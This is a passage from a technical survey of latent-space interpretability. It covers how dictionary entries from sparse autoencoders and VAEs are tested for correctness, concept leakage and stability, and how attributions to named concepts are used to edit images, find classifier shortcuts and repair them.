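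Learning the dictionary as well is harder. Under Gaussian assumptions, the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the number of directions, so a dictionary twice as large needs at least four times the data. Noise raises the requirement further. Enlarging an SAE without collecting more data may therefore make its extra entries less reliable.

Poor optimisation could also cause the instability, since an SAE's simple encoder only approximates the best choice of active directions. Valentin and colleagues tested this with a different algorithm, which alternates between choosing the active directions for each vector and updating the directions one batch at a time. It performed about as well as SAEs on six standard measures, which suggests that SAEs already find good solutions, although two dictionaries can score equally well and still contain different directions.

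An analyst can also train several SAEs and keep only the directions that recur, much as Lang and colleagues match the coordinates of their VAEs. For the Llama 3 dictionary, this would remove about 70% of the entries. Some of the rest could still have more than one meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Every run could then merge them into the same direction, and the analyst would keep it because it recurs.

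## How can one tell whether a dictionary entry is right?

A direction can have the wrong name even if it appears in every training run, and an accurate name may describe only part of what a coordinate does. To check an entry, we need a definition of "right" and tests that a wrong entry could fail.

### Turning one knob at a time

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, base their definition on an imagined experiment. A person has a set of knobs, each of which controls one concept in the world, such as the size or colour of an object in a photograph. The person turns one knob and watches the model's coordinates. If the same coordinate responds every time the "size" knob turns, the person can name it "size". The coordinates are aligned with the person's concepts if two conditions hold:

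1. A coordinate stays the same as long as its own concept does, whatever happens to the other concepts.
2. On average, the coordinate always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second condition is needed because a disentangled coordinate can still be unreadable. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 for objects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres. It depends on size alone, but a reader who sees it rise cannot tell whether the object grew or shrank.

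The definition allows several coordinates to each represent the same concept. A looser version matches groups of coordinates to groups of concepts, which allows a model to store an object's position as an angle and a distance. Concepts can also influence one another. For example, heating metal changes its colour, so changing the "temperature" coordinate should also change the "colour" coordinate.

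Whether a dictionary entry is right can depend on who reads it, because readers understand different concepts. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

This definition concerns how a coordinate depends on the world, so it tests the encoder. That suits an attribution for a model that predicts a patient's risk from encoded measurements. An edit instead changes a coordinate and uses the decoder to produce a new picture, so an entry meant for editing needs separate tests. Marconato and colleagues leave the direction from coordinate to picture out of their naming experiment.

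### Concept leakage

A coordinate can detect the concept it is labelled with perfectly and still violate the first condition by also carrying information about other concepts. This is called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" coordinate, because the team helps it to recognise men.

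Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate the problem with a model whose output should be 1 if either of two concepts is present. Suppose that each concept occurs in half of the items, independently of the other, and that the coordinate for concept 1 takes these values:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct output | Coordinate for concept 1 |
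|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | 1 | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | 1 | 0.9 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the coordinate identifies concept 1 without error, but its exact value also reveals the output. The coordinate carries 0.81 bits of information about the output, while concept 1 carries only 0.31. Parisini and colleagues call this kind of excess concepts-task leakage. The coordinate also carries half a bit about concept 2, although concept 1 provides none, and they call this interconcept leakage. When only concept 2 is present, an attribution method can credit concept 1 because the coordinate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even though concept 1 is absent.

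They also describe how leakage could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may encode information about spread in the "grade" coordinate. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the correction also erases that information and changes the recommendation for no medical reason.

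*GlanceNets* (2022) measured leakage on handwritten digits. It trained two coordinates to detect the digits 4 and 5, using only labelled images of 4s and 5s, then used those coordinates to sort the other eight digits into even and odd. Coordinates that recorded only "4" and "5" should do no better than guessing. The leakage score is twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored about 28%, meaning it was right about 64% of the time.

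GlanceNet, a VAE with labelled coordinates that also rejects unfamiliar inputs, had leakage of about 2%, but its coordinates were no cleaner. The low score came from the rejection step. The model flagged about 85% of the test images as unfamiliar, and the team gave those images random labels. Without this step, leakage returned to around 30%. Rejection is a sensible safeguard, but it only restricts which inputs an entry applies to and doesn't correct the entry.

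In a second experiment, the team used dSprites images in which shape, size and rotation varied but position hardly did. They trained coordinates on labels for the three varying factors, then used those coordinates to classify new images by position. Leakage was 80% for the concept bottleneck and 98% for the labelled VAE without rejection. A check on images like those used in training would not have revealed this, because their positions barely varied.

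A low leakage score can also mean that a model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed Parisini and colleagues' two leakage measures for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 and 0.000, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Attributing its prediction to those concepts would therefore misdescribe how the model computes the label.

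Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a "scales" concept will be inaccurate unless information about scales gets through some other way. He proposes training such models to predict well when a person has set every concept to its correct value, which he finds can preserve both accuracy and the benefit of human corrections. He adds that an incomplete list cannot fully explain a model's predictions even when there is no leakage. This is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a predictor, but it doesn't make the dictionary entry right, because the credit given to a leaky coordinate still covers more than the concept it is named after.

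### Does the name predict when the entry is active?

The most common test is to predict a coordinate's activations from its name alone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a version for SAEs called simulation. A language model reads texts that activate a direction and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict the direction's activation on other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Two versions that need less computation use yes-or-no questions: whether a text contains anything that fits the name (detection), and whether marked words in a text fit it (fuzzing). In the four-way choice test on BigGAN, people did a similar task, matching words to edited pictures.

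A wrong name can pass a test if both the naming and the testing used only the strongest activations. If a direction responds most to albatrosses but also, more weakly, to any white bird, "albatross" will fit the top ten examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. One language model writes the description from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different language model then tests the description on separate articles, with up to 50 active examples from across the range and 50 inactive ones. A harder version of the test takes the inactive examples from texts that activate a similar direction, so a name that is too broad should fail.

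The way researchers build test items can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen SAE directions on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such names and scores. The site cuts each active example so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the name and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Averaged over active and inactive examples, it was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the names.

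The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. The rule's expected accuracy was still 88.0% when the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead. Little evidence suggests that the language models used this shortcut, although only 16 items per model could have revealed it. A high score on these items is still poor evidence that a name is right, since a method that ignores the name can score higher.

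To address this, Chen cuts ordinary text at random points and repeats the test with the names shuffled between directions. Over 49 directions, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right names, and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. So the names contain some information about the activations, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

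Even an accurate name may fail to identify a direction, because, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out, one description can fit many directions. If 50 directions respond to place names, "place names" may predict each of them fairly well without telling them apart. The paper also cites a finding that SAEs trained on language models with random weights get scores similar to those for trained models. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so a name can predict a direction's activations even if the direction reflects nothing the network has learned.

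### How many machine-written names are good?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, checked the names that three language models had each given to all 16,384 directions in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9b. They asked three interpretability researchers to each give a final verdict on between 85 and 106 directions by hand, then trained classifiers on those decisions to label the rest. On this basis, 45% to 51% of the directions had good names. Another 43% to 46% responded to examples with no common pattern, so rewriting their names would not have helped.

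These percentages are rough. The team compared the labels with a reference set of 233 directions, which one team member labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult cases, which probably lowers both sets of scores.

The researchers were nevertheless better than automatic scores at spotting directions without a pattern. Their labels correctly identified 67% to 87% of these directions in the reference set. A rule that used only the scores identified 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. However, the rule was lenient, because its cutoff was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that random guessing gives.

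Some errors appear only when someone compares two entries. One direction responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own direction. Each name looked accurate by itself, but an analyst using the first direction to total the credit for words beginning with "sta" would have missed "state", one of the most common.

### Do the examples belong together?

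A direction that responds to both mobile phones and rulers cannot have a good short name. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score that detects this problem without using names. They run many images through the model and rescale each direction's activations to lie between 0 and 1. A separate image network measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, the monosemanticity score is

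$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

which is the average similarity, with most weight on pairs that both activate the direction strongly. Suppose two photographs of parrots have activations of 1 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each. If the ruler's activation is 0.1, the score is 0.75. If it is 0.5, the score falls to 0.48.

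To test whether people agree with the score, the team showed 71 online workers pairs of image sets and asked which set in each pair was more focused on a single thing. Three workers answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority chose the higher-scoring set 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore good for separating clear directions from muddled ones but poor for ranking directions with similar scores.

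By this measure, SAEs improved on CLIP's original neurons. Even an SAE with no more directions than the layer had neurons gave better scores for about 90% of them.

A high score does not confirm a name. A direction that activates on similar close-up photographs of koalas might respond to the animal, to grey fur or to the close-up framing. A direction that activates on only two images gets a score equal to their similarity, so two near-duplicates are enough for a score close to 1. The score may also be too low for abstract entries. A direction for "red" could respond correctly to cars, apples and sunsets, but the similarity computed by an image network may be low for these images.

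### Does moving the entry change the right property?

The tests so far involve observing when an entry is active. The next step is to change the coordinate, decode the result and use human raters or a separate classifier to check whether the named property has changed. An entry that passed the earlier tests can fail this one. In Kulkarni and colleagues' concept bottlenecks, about half of the edits failed.

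If a model has no image decoder, analysts can look for the effect in its later output. Pach and colleagues fix one SAE activation at a chosen value throughout CLIP's representation of an image, convert the result back, and pass it to a language model that answers questions about the image. They report that this can make the answers include or omit the chosen concept without changing the language model.

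A wrong entry can pass this test if the direction actually changes a correlated property. Suppose a "smile" direction mainly makes faces more feminine, and the classifier used to check the edits was trained on photographs in which women smiled more often than men. The classifier may then score the edited faces as smiling more. Checking the edits with people, or with a classifier trained on different data, makes this error less likely.

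The analyst must also measure what else changed, but can measure only the properties on a list. Hats were on the list Haas and colleagues used, so they could notice that their corrected "glasses" direction also affected hats. A direction that passes such a check may still change attributes that are not on the list.

### Decode, encode again and compare

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to look for side effects without a list of properties. Their latent response function decodes a latent vector and encodes the result:

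$$r(z) = E(D(z))$$

where $E$ returns the encoder's means. If the encoder and decoder agree about $z$, then $r(z)$ is close to $z$.

Suppose a model stores hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, using two coordinates. An analyst starts at $(1, 0)$ and sets the second coordinate to 1. The new point, $(1, 1)$, lies off the circle, where there was no training data. If the decoder draws the nearest hue, the encoder maps the result to $(0.71, 0.71)$. Both coordinates now differ from their starting values, although the analyst changed only one, so the two need a joint entry for hue.

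To summarise such effects, Leeb and colleagues replace coordinate $j$ by a random value $\tilde z_j$ and record the response of coordinate $k$:

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_k(z \text{ with } z_j \leftarrow \tilde z_j) - r_k(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

The diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is near 1 if the encoder fully recovers the change and near 0 if the coordinate has collapsed. A large off-diagonal entry means that moving one coordinate affects another.

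In a β-VAE with 24 coordinates, trained on 3DShapes, coordinate 4 predicted an object's scale well, so a dictionary based on prediction would have misleadingly named it "scale". But changing coordinate 20 moved coordinate 4, while changing coordinate 4 did not move coordinate 20. Further tests with the true factor values showed that coordinate 20 was the main control on scale. Coordinate 4 was involved in shape, and it correlated with scale because of its link to coordinate 20.

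For those further tests, Leeb and colleagues took groups of images that differed in only one factor and drew the replacement values from each group. They computed a causal disentanglement score, which is 1 if each coordinate responds to only one factor. As β increased from 1 to 8 in models with 24 coordinates, this score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while the DCI score, which relies on prediction, rose from 0.49 to 0.73. Leeb and colleagues suggest that accidental correlations lower the DCI score, but the gap could also come from differences in how the two scores are calculated.

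### Edits that leave the data behind

A large difference between $r(z)$ and $z$ is a warning that the encoder maps the decoded image to a different latent vector from the one that produced it. Regions where this happens are called holes, and a latent traversal can enter one without any obvious sign in the coordinates. When Leeb and colleagues moved in a straight line between two encoded 3DShapes images, the intermediate images had blurred, unrealistic shadows. A curved path that stayed near the encoded data gave better images. An entry based on the straight path might describe the faulty shadows as part of the concept. Integrated gradients also follows a straight line from the baseline, so its attributions could include gradients from vectors that correspond to no realistic input.

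A small difference between $z$ and $r(z)$ does not prove that $z$ lies in a region with data. In a test on points arranged in a double helix, the difference was small where the data lay but also in some regions without data. Leeb and colleagues therefore also checked whether the response function moves nearby vectors together, as it does around real data, or pushes them apart. The method can also miss side effects that the encoder does not encode, such as a faint scar that an edit adds to a face. And because the response function uses no human labels, it can show that one coordinate affects another but not what either one means.

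### Does the entry return after retraining?

To test stability, an analyst retrains the model with a new random seed and looks for a coordinate or direction that responds to the same held-out items in the same way. The analyst can then have the match named again, without revealing the old name, and compare the two names. Many SAE entries would fail at the matching step because SAEs differ so much between seeds.

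An entry can recur across training runs and still be wrong, because every run may merge features that always occur together in the data. For example, an "albatross" direction may also respond to the sea. New photographs of albatrosses on land would reveal this error, but more training runs on the old photographs would not.

Failing this test also counts less against an entry than failing the others. Marconato and colleagues' definition concerns one trained model, so a direction that never appears in another model can still be correctly named in the model where someone found it. The direction's attributions can guide decisions about that model, but they are weak evidence about how the data arose.

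## What can be done with an attribution once the coordinates have names?

A tested dictionary makes an attribution readable by translating a statement about $z_7$ into one about stripes, glasses or interferon. The attribution is actionable only if someone can also use it to decide what to change or check, and the predicted effect then occurs.

### Credit in the dictionary's terms

Suppose the dictionary contains directions $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, each with a name. We can write the latent vector as

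$$z = \sum_j c_j e_j + r$$

where $c_j$ is the amount of concept $j$ and $r$ is the remainder, the part of $z$ that the entries do not express. Value times gradient then gives concept $j$ the credit

$$c_j \,(e_j \cdot \nabla h)$$

and gives the remainder $r \cdot \nabla h$. The credits add up to $z \cdot \nabla h$, the same total as in the original coordinates.

Take $h(z) = z_1 + z_2$ and $z = (2, 1)$, so the output is 3. The table compares two dictionaries that share their first entry, $(1, 0)$:

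| Second entry | Amounts $c_1$, $c_2$ | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1, $\sqrt{2}$ | 1, 2 |

The first concept's credit halves, although its entry, the model and the input are unchanged. The new second entry points partly along the first coordinate, so the sum needs less of the first entry. A concept's credit therefore depends on the whole dictionary, so an analyst who reports it should publish the other entries too.

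Both credits are correct predictions, but about different edits. Removing the first concept means subtracting $(2, 0)$ with the first dictionary, which lowers the output to 1, and subtracting $(1, 0)$ with the second, which lowers it to 2. The sensitivity $e_1 \cdot \nabla h$ is 1 in both cases, so adding one unit of the first concept raises the output by 1 whatever the other dictionary entry is. Someone planning a small change needs only the sensitivity.

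The single-direction formula, $(u \cdot z)(u \cdot \nabla h)$, avoids this dependence but counts any overlap twice, as it did for age and gender. With the second dictionary, it gives credits of 2 and 3 for an output of 3. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for dictionaries built from average activations. The vector for an attribute does not depend on which other attributes the analyst included, but the method cannot adjust the vectors of redundant attributes to account for their overlap, so these vectors reconstruct the activations badly.

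### Why the remainder needs its own line

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to raw inputs instead of latent vectors. The method approximates an input as a weighted sum of a few dictionary elements, then keeps the difference as an extra element for that input alone. Without this element, the model would receive a slightly different input, and the explanation might concern a different prediction. Keeping the difference also lets a suitable attribution method give credits that add up to the actual output.

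A short remainder can receive a lot of credit. If $r = (0, 0.1)$ and $h$ rises by 50 for each unit of the second coordinate, the remainder's credit is 5. A dictionary that reconstructs 99% of the variance may therefore leave much more than 1% of an output unexplained.

Some of the remainder is credit that belongs to correctly named concepts, because a sparsity penalty shrinks the amounts $c_j$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even a large remainder can have structure predictable from the original activation, so it isn't necessarily noise. The remainder may also include a concept that has no dictionary entry. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which training leaves such a concept in the remainder permanently, which can happen if the concept varies widely while the existing entries are inactive.

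However, a small remainder does not prove that the dictionary is complete. The same paper shows that if "labrador" never occurs without "dog", an optimal dictionary with a "dog" entry absorbs the labrador direction into that entry, so the credit for "labrador" appears under "dog".

### Editing faces to check Shapley values

De Mijolla and colleagues obtained their clear result on dSprites partly because they first rotated the latent space to line up two coordinates with horizontal and vertical position. In one image they explained, the shape had no white pixels in the top half, and its vertical position received most of the credit for the classifier's answer. Its size received negative credit because the shape was as large as possible, and large shapes usually put more white pixels in the top half.

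They then studied a network that predicts with 78.7% accuracy whether the annotators of CelebA had labelled a face "attractive". They replaced the VAE with a generator trained to change labelled attributes such as age, hair colour and glasses. Averaged over the dataset, gender received the most credit. Women in the dataset are more than twice as likely as men to have the label, so the network had learned a bias in the annotations.

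The explanation includes a bar called "unlabelled", which shows the remainder. The team computed it by swapping in other photographs while the generator held the labelled attributes fixed. For one man whom the network classed as attractive, this bar received a large part of the credit, so the named attributes explained little of the classification.

The team also checked the credits by editing one attribute at a time and running the network again. The output changed much more when the edited attribute had a large credit than when it had a small one. In a second check, on a network that detects slightly open mouths, most of the credit went to the attribute "mouth slightly open", as it should.

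These checks support the ranking, but they use the same generator as the credits, so any hidden side effect of its edits would affect both. For one person, the edit for "young" was hardly visible but still changed the prediction considerably. De Mijolla and colleagues conclude that the network uses a real pattern that people barely notice. But the generator might have added something unrelated to age, and distinguishing between these explanations would require real photographs.

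### Searching for coordinates that change a decision

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which starts from a classifier's decision and looks for coordinates that change it. StylEx trains a StyleGAN and an encoder together to regenerate images so that the classifier's output is the same for the copy as for the original. A generator trained without the classifier can miss details the classifier depends on. When trained this way on retinal photographs, the generator produced only healthy eyes.

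The search runs over the generator's style coordinates, the numbers that control each of its layers:

1. In every image, raise and lower each coordinate and record how the classifier's score for the target class changes.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
3. Set aside the images whose score this change raised by more than a threshold.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining images.

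This is the replacement method of attribution, applied to thousands of coordinates in turn. To see whether the selected coordinates were enough to explain decisions, the team changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
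| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten coordinates were rarely enough. With 40, the decision flipped in 94% of images.

Two user studies tested whether people can understand the coordinates, which flips alone don't show. In the first, people watched two animations of one coordinate and then had to recognise the same coordinate in one of two further animations. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, other people described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the leading coordinate of the age classifier. For all but one of the coordinates tested, all the descriptions had a word in common, compared with fewer than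 half of the coordinates chosen by an older method.

StylEx therefore meets both criteria for faces and pets, since people agreed on names for the coordinates without help and changing the coordinates changed the real classifier's decisions. People were asked to describe only the most prominent change, so their descriptions would not reveal smaller side effects.

An engineer may learn nothing new from the coordinate with the largest effect. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input that would have produced a different output. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, point out that many methods explain a smile classifier by adding or removing a smile. Their method, DiVE, looks for less obvious changes.

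DiVE encodes a face with a β-TCVAE and uses gradient descent to find several small changes to $z$ that alter the classifier's decision. Penalties keep each new image close to the original and make the changes differ from one another. DiVE estimates each coordinate's influence from the average squared gradient of the classifier's log-probability, and steers the search away from the most influential coordinates to avoid obvious changes. Its best version groups coordinates that influence the classifier together and restricts each change to one group.

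An explanation counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's answer but not that of a second, independently trained network. For a classifier of youth, 51% of DiVE's explanations were non-trivial, compared with 5% for an earlier method. But each explanation changed an average of 4.6 facial attributes, so a single name would seldom describe it.

They also planted a bias and tested whether DiVE would find it. They trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, then measured how often the explanations changed the person's gender:

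| Requested change | Measured by DiVE | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| To "smiling" | 22% | 75% |
| To "not smiling" | 36% | 67% |

For a classifier without the planted bias, the rates were 10% and 7%. So DiVE correctly indicated that the first classifier was biased, but greatly understated the size of the bias. An engineer could use the explanations to decide what to investigate, but not to judge whether a bias is small enough to ignore.

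### A material that nobody changed

Slautin and colleagues compared their SHAP values with importance scores from attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input. On artificial spectra with three peaks, where only the first peak mattered, both methods picked out the right region, with an error of about 3% of its average position for attention and about 13% for SHAP.

For the lead titanate film, attention scores and SHAP both indicated that the bias voltage depended mainly on the coordinates linked to c-domains, the regions whose polarisation points up or down through the film. A separate network that predicted the voltage directly from image patches also relied on the c-domain pattern. A plausible physical reason is that built-in electric fields can differ between c-domains of opposite polarisation, and these fields would shift the voltage.

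The pattern of a-domains, where the polarisation lies in the plane of the film, was the feature that stayed spread over several coordinates. The team concluded that these regions largely determine how hard it is to switch the polarisation. But the importance scores for the switching voltage were almost uniform, so an engineer could not use them to decide which coordinate to examine.

All of this evidence is observational. The two scoring methods and the direct predictor used the same film, so they could all reflect the same accidental correlation. The structural image and the properties to be predicted also came from the same measured voltage loops, which could create some of the relationship between them. The attribution suggests an experiment in which one reverses the polarisation of a chosen c-domain, predicts the new bias voltage, and then measures it, but the team did not report one.

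### Repairing a classifier

When a classifier's decision is attributed to a misleading cue, one can test the attribution by removing the classifier's reliance on the cue and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes. Schnake and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits. They added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a 6, so that a network could recognise a 6 by the mark alone. They then found the dictionary elements whose attributions overlapped most with the mark, removed them from the training images, and retrained the network.

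On test images where the mark appeared equally often with every digit, the new networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. The best results required removing only 1.0% to 5.8% of the dictionary. But the team gave the algorithm the mark's location and used test accuracy to choose how much to remove. The experiment shows that a dictionary can isolate a known defect well enough to remove it, but not that it would have revealed the defect without that information.

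Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, address the harder problem of finding the cue. Their system, DiDAE, pairs a fixed image encoder such as CLIP with a diffusion model that turns edited latent vectors back into images. For natural photographs they used a public SAE dictionary of 6,144 directions, and ranked the directions for a given classifier as follows:

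1. Approximate the classifier by a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions.
2. For each image and each of these directions, move the amount $c_j$ to the highest or lowest value seen in the data.
3. If the approximation predicts a different decision, decode the edited vector into an image.
4. Run the real classifier on that image, then encode it again to check that $c_j$ moved the intended way.

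An edit that passes the last step is a verified flip. There can be far fewer verified flips than the latent space predicts. The team had planted a shortcut in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by selecting training images according to whether they contained a jet of water. The water-jet direction had 444 predicted flips, of which 92 were verified. A direction named "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of predicted flips, 309, but only 4 were verified. Some failures may be due to the decoder, which often failed to render the intended change in this kind of photograph.

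Next, someone reviewed pairs of images from before and after the edits and marked each direction as a legitimate cue or a shortcut. The team added the edited images for the shortcuts to the training data with their original labels, and trained the classifier further. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups defined by class and shortcut:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 74% | 87% |
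| Crocodile or lizard | 57% | 64% |
| Freight or passenger car | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5% | 98.1% |

The fireboat result is the most convincing, because the improvement occurred where the explanation predicted. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, and only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. In the railway task, where nobody had planted a shortcut, DiDAE found that the classifier relied on railway tracks. But the gain rests on very few mistakes, because the classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test images with tracks before the repair. The first author made the judgements for both tasks, so the results do not show that an independent user would mark the same directions.

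The edited images often showed that the dictionary's automatic names were inaccurate. The direction called "tracks" represented a view along a receding railway line, and the classifier labelled even an empty line as a freight car. The direction called "bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue. Verification confirms that the amount of a direction and the classifier's decision both changed, but it does not test the direction's name. Bender and colleagues concede that several directions passed with names "too noisy to act on".

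They also tried deleting the shortcut's direction from the latent vectors and retraining a simple classifier on what remained. On photographs of faces, with gender as a shortcut for blond hair, this removed 23% of the error, while training on edited images removed 71%. They explain that the encoder stores the same concept in several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves the others in place.

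### Tracing credit inside an image generator

The quantity $h$ can also be an activation inside the model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measure how strongly one learned direction in a diffusion model activates another. They work mainly with a fast version of FLUX.1, which processes text and image in separate streams and creates a picture in four steps. They replace some of its layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They also hold the attention weights at their values for the current prompt, which makes the remaining calculation linear once the set of active directions is fixed.

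The credit from one direction to a later one is then the earlier direction's activation times the dot product of its vector with a gradient, as in the formula for $c_j$. The transcoders' errors appear as separate items. For directions in the image stream, the learned directions carried 46% of the credit after the team simplified the results, and the error terms carried 30%, so an explanation limited to the named directions would leave out more than half of the credit. For directions in the text stream, the learned directions carried 84%.

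Across 20 examples, the share of credit from the text stream fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last, which suggests that edits to the text stream should work only early on. The team tested this by suppressing the text directions for "cat". Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it.

In another test, they asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw in red. The credits showed that words such as "stop sign" activate a "red" direction in the image stream. Suppressing that direction alone helped somewhat, so the team added three more directions and compared ways of choosing them. An annotator who did not know which method had produced each picture judged 240 pictures per method:

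| Directions suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and three that are usually active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three chosen by attribution | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The predicted effect occurred, but for colour, attribution's advantage over choosing directions that are usually active together was not statistically significant. Attribution mainly reduced the damage to the object. It failed for a blue strawberry, which disappeared in all 30 pictures, perhaps because strawberries are recognised partly by their redness. On two other image generators, with a vision-language model as the judge, attribution beat the same alternative by 19 and 24 percentage points.

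These experiments test the direction of an influence better than its size. The team multiplied the activations by −80, although a transcoder never produces negative activations. The examples also came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 directions and 150 sets of credits, so we cannot infer from them how often a typical attribution would lead to a successful edit.

### Changing the model's input and changing the world

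All these edits change what a model receives or computes. *Explaining in Style* warns that an edit which changes the classifier's output need not change the true label. Adding glasses to a photograph can make the age classifier classify the person as older, and putting on real glasses might do so too, but neither changes the person's age.

Acting on an attribution in the world requires two further assumptions. The first concerns what else changes. The credit formula considers one concept at a time, but a real intervention can alter several:

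$$\Delta h \approx \sum_k (e_k \cdot \nabla h)\, \Delta c_k + \Delta r \cdot \nabla h$$

In the first dictionary of the worked example, both sensitivities are 1. If a treatment lowers $c_1$ by 1 but also raises $c_2$ by 0.6, the output falls by only 0.4. No attribution method can give the 0.6, because that number depends on how the treatment works.

The second assumption is that the real outcome changes as the model's output does. Schnake and colleagues explain a network that distinguishes narrow from wide QRS complexes, the sharp spikes in a heart trace as the main chambers contract. Their dictionary of 300,000 waveforms with known widths lets a cardiologist see which widths the network responds to. A wide complex can be a sign of structural heart disease. If a risk model's prediction were attributed to "wide complex", narrowing the spike in a decoded trace would lower the predicted risk.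 A drug that narrowed the real spike without treating the disease might not reduce the patient's actual risk.

In medicine, researchers have so far used such attributions mainly to form hypotheses. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes how Lang et al. (2024) applied StylEx to photographs of eyes and to chest X-rays to look for visible features that correlate with demographic information and disease. The review notes that the method cannot establish causes, and that social factors may explain some of the correlations. The gene-programme models have stronger experimental support, because the interferon coordinates rose when experimenters treated real cells with interferon-β. But that experiment tested whether the coordinates respond to a known treatment. To test an attribution, researchers would have to use it to choose a treatment, predict the result and measure what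 happens to the cells.

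## Can latent spaces be used without naming the coordinates?

Dictionary entries take work to build and test, and many fail, but some uses of a latent space may not need them. A reader can look at pictures instead of words, compare a new case with known ones, use quantities that are the same in every equivalent model, or trace the attribution back to the original measurements. These methods don't require naming a coordinate such as $z_7$, but they answer different questions from an attribution to named coordinates.

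### What words leave out

Olah and colleagues, who introduced the semantic dictionary in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, argue that reducing a neuron to a word loses information even when the word fits. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. A dictionary of words would label them all "floppy ear", so a reader could not tell them apart. Other patterns are familiar but have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns that match no human idea. They therefore prefer to describe neurons with examples in the same medium as the data, such as sound clips for an audio network.

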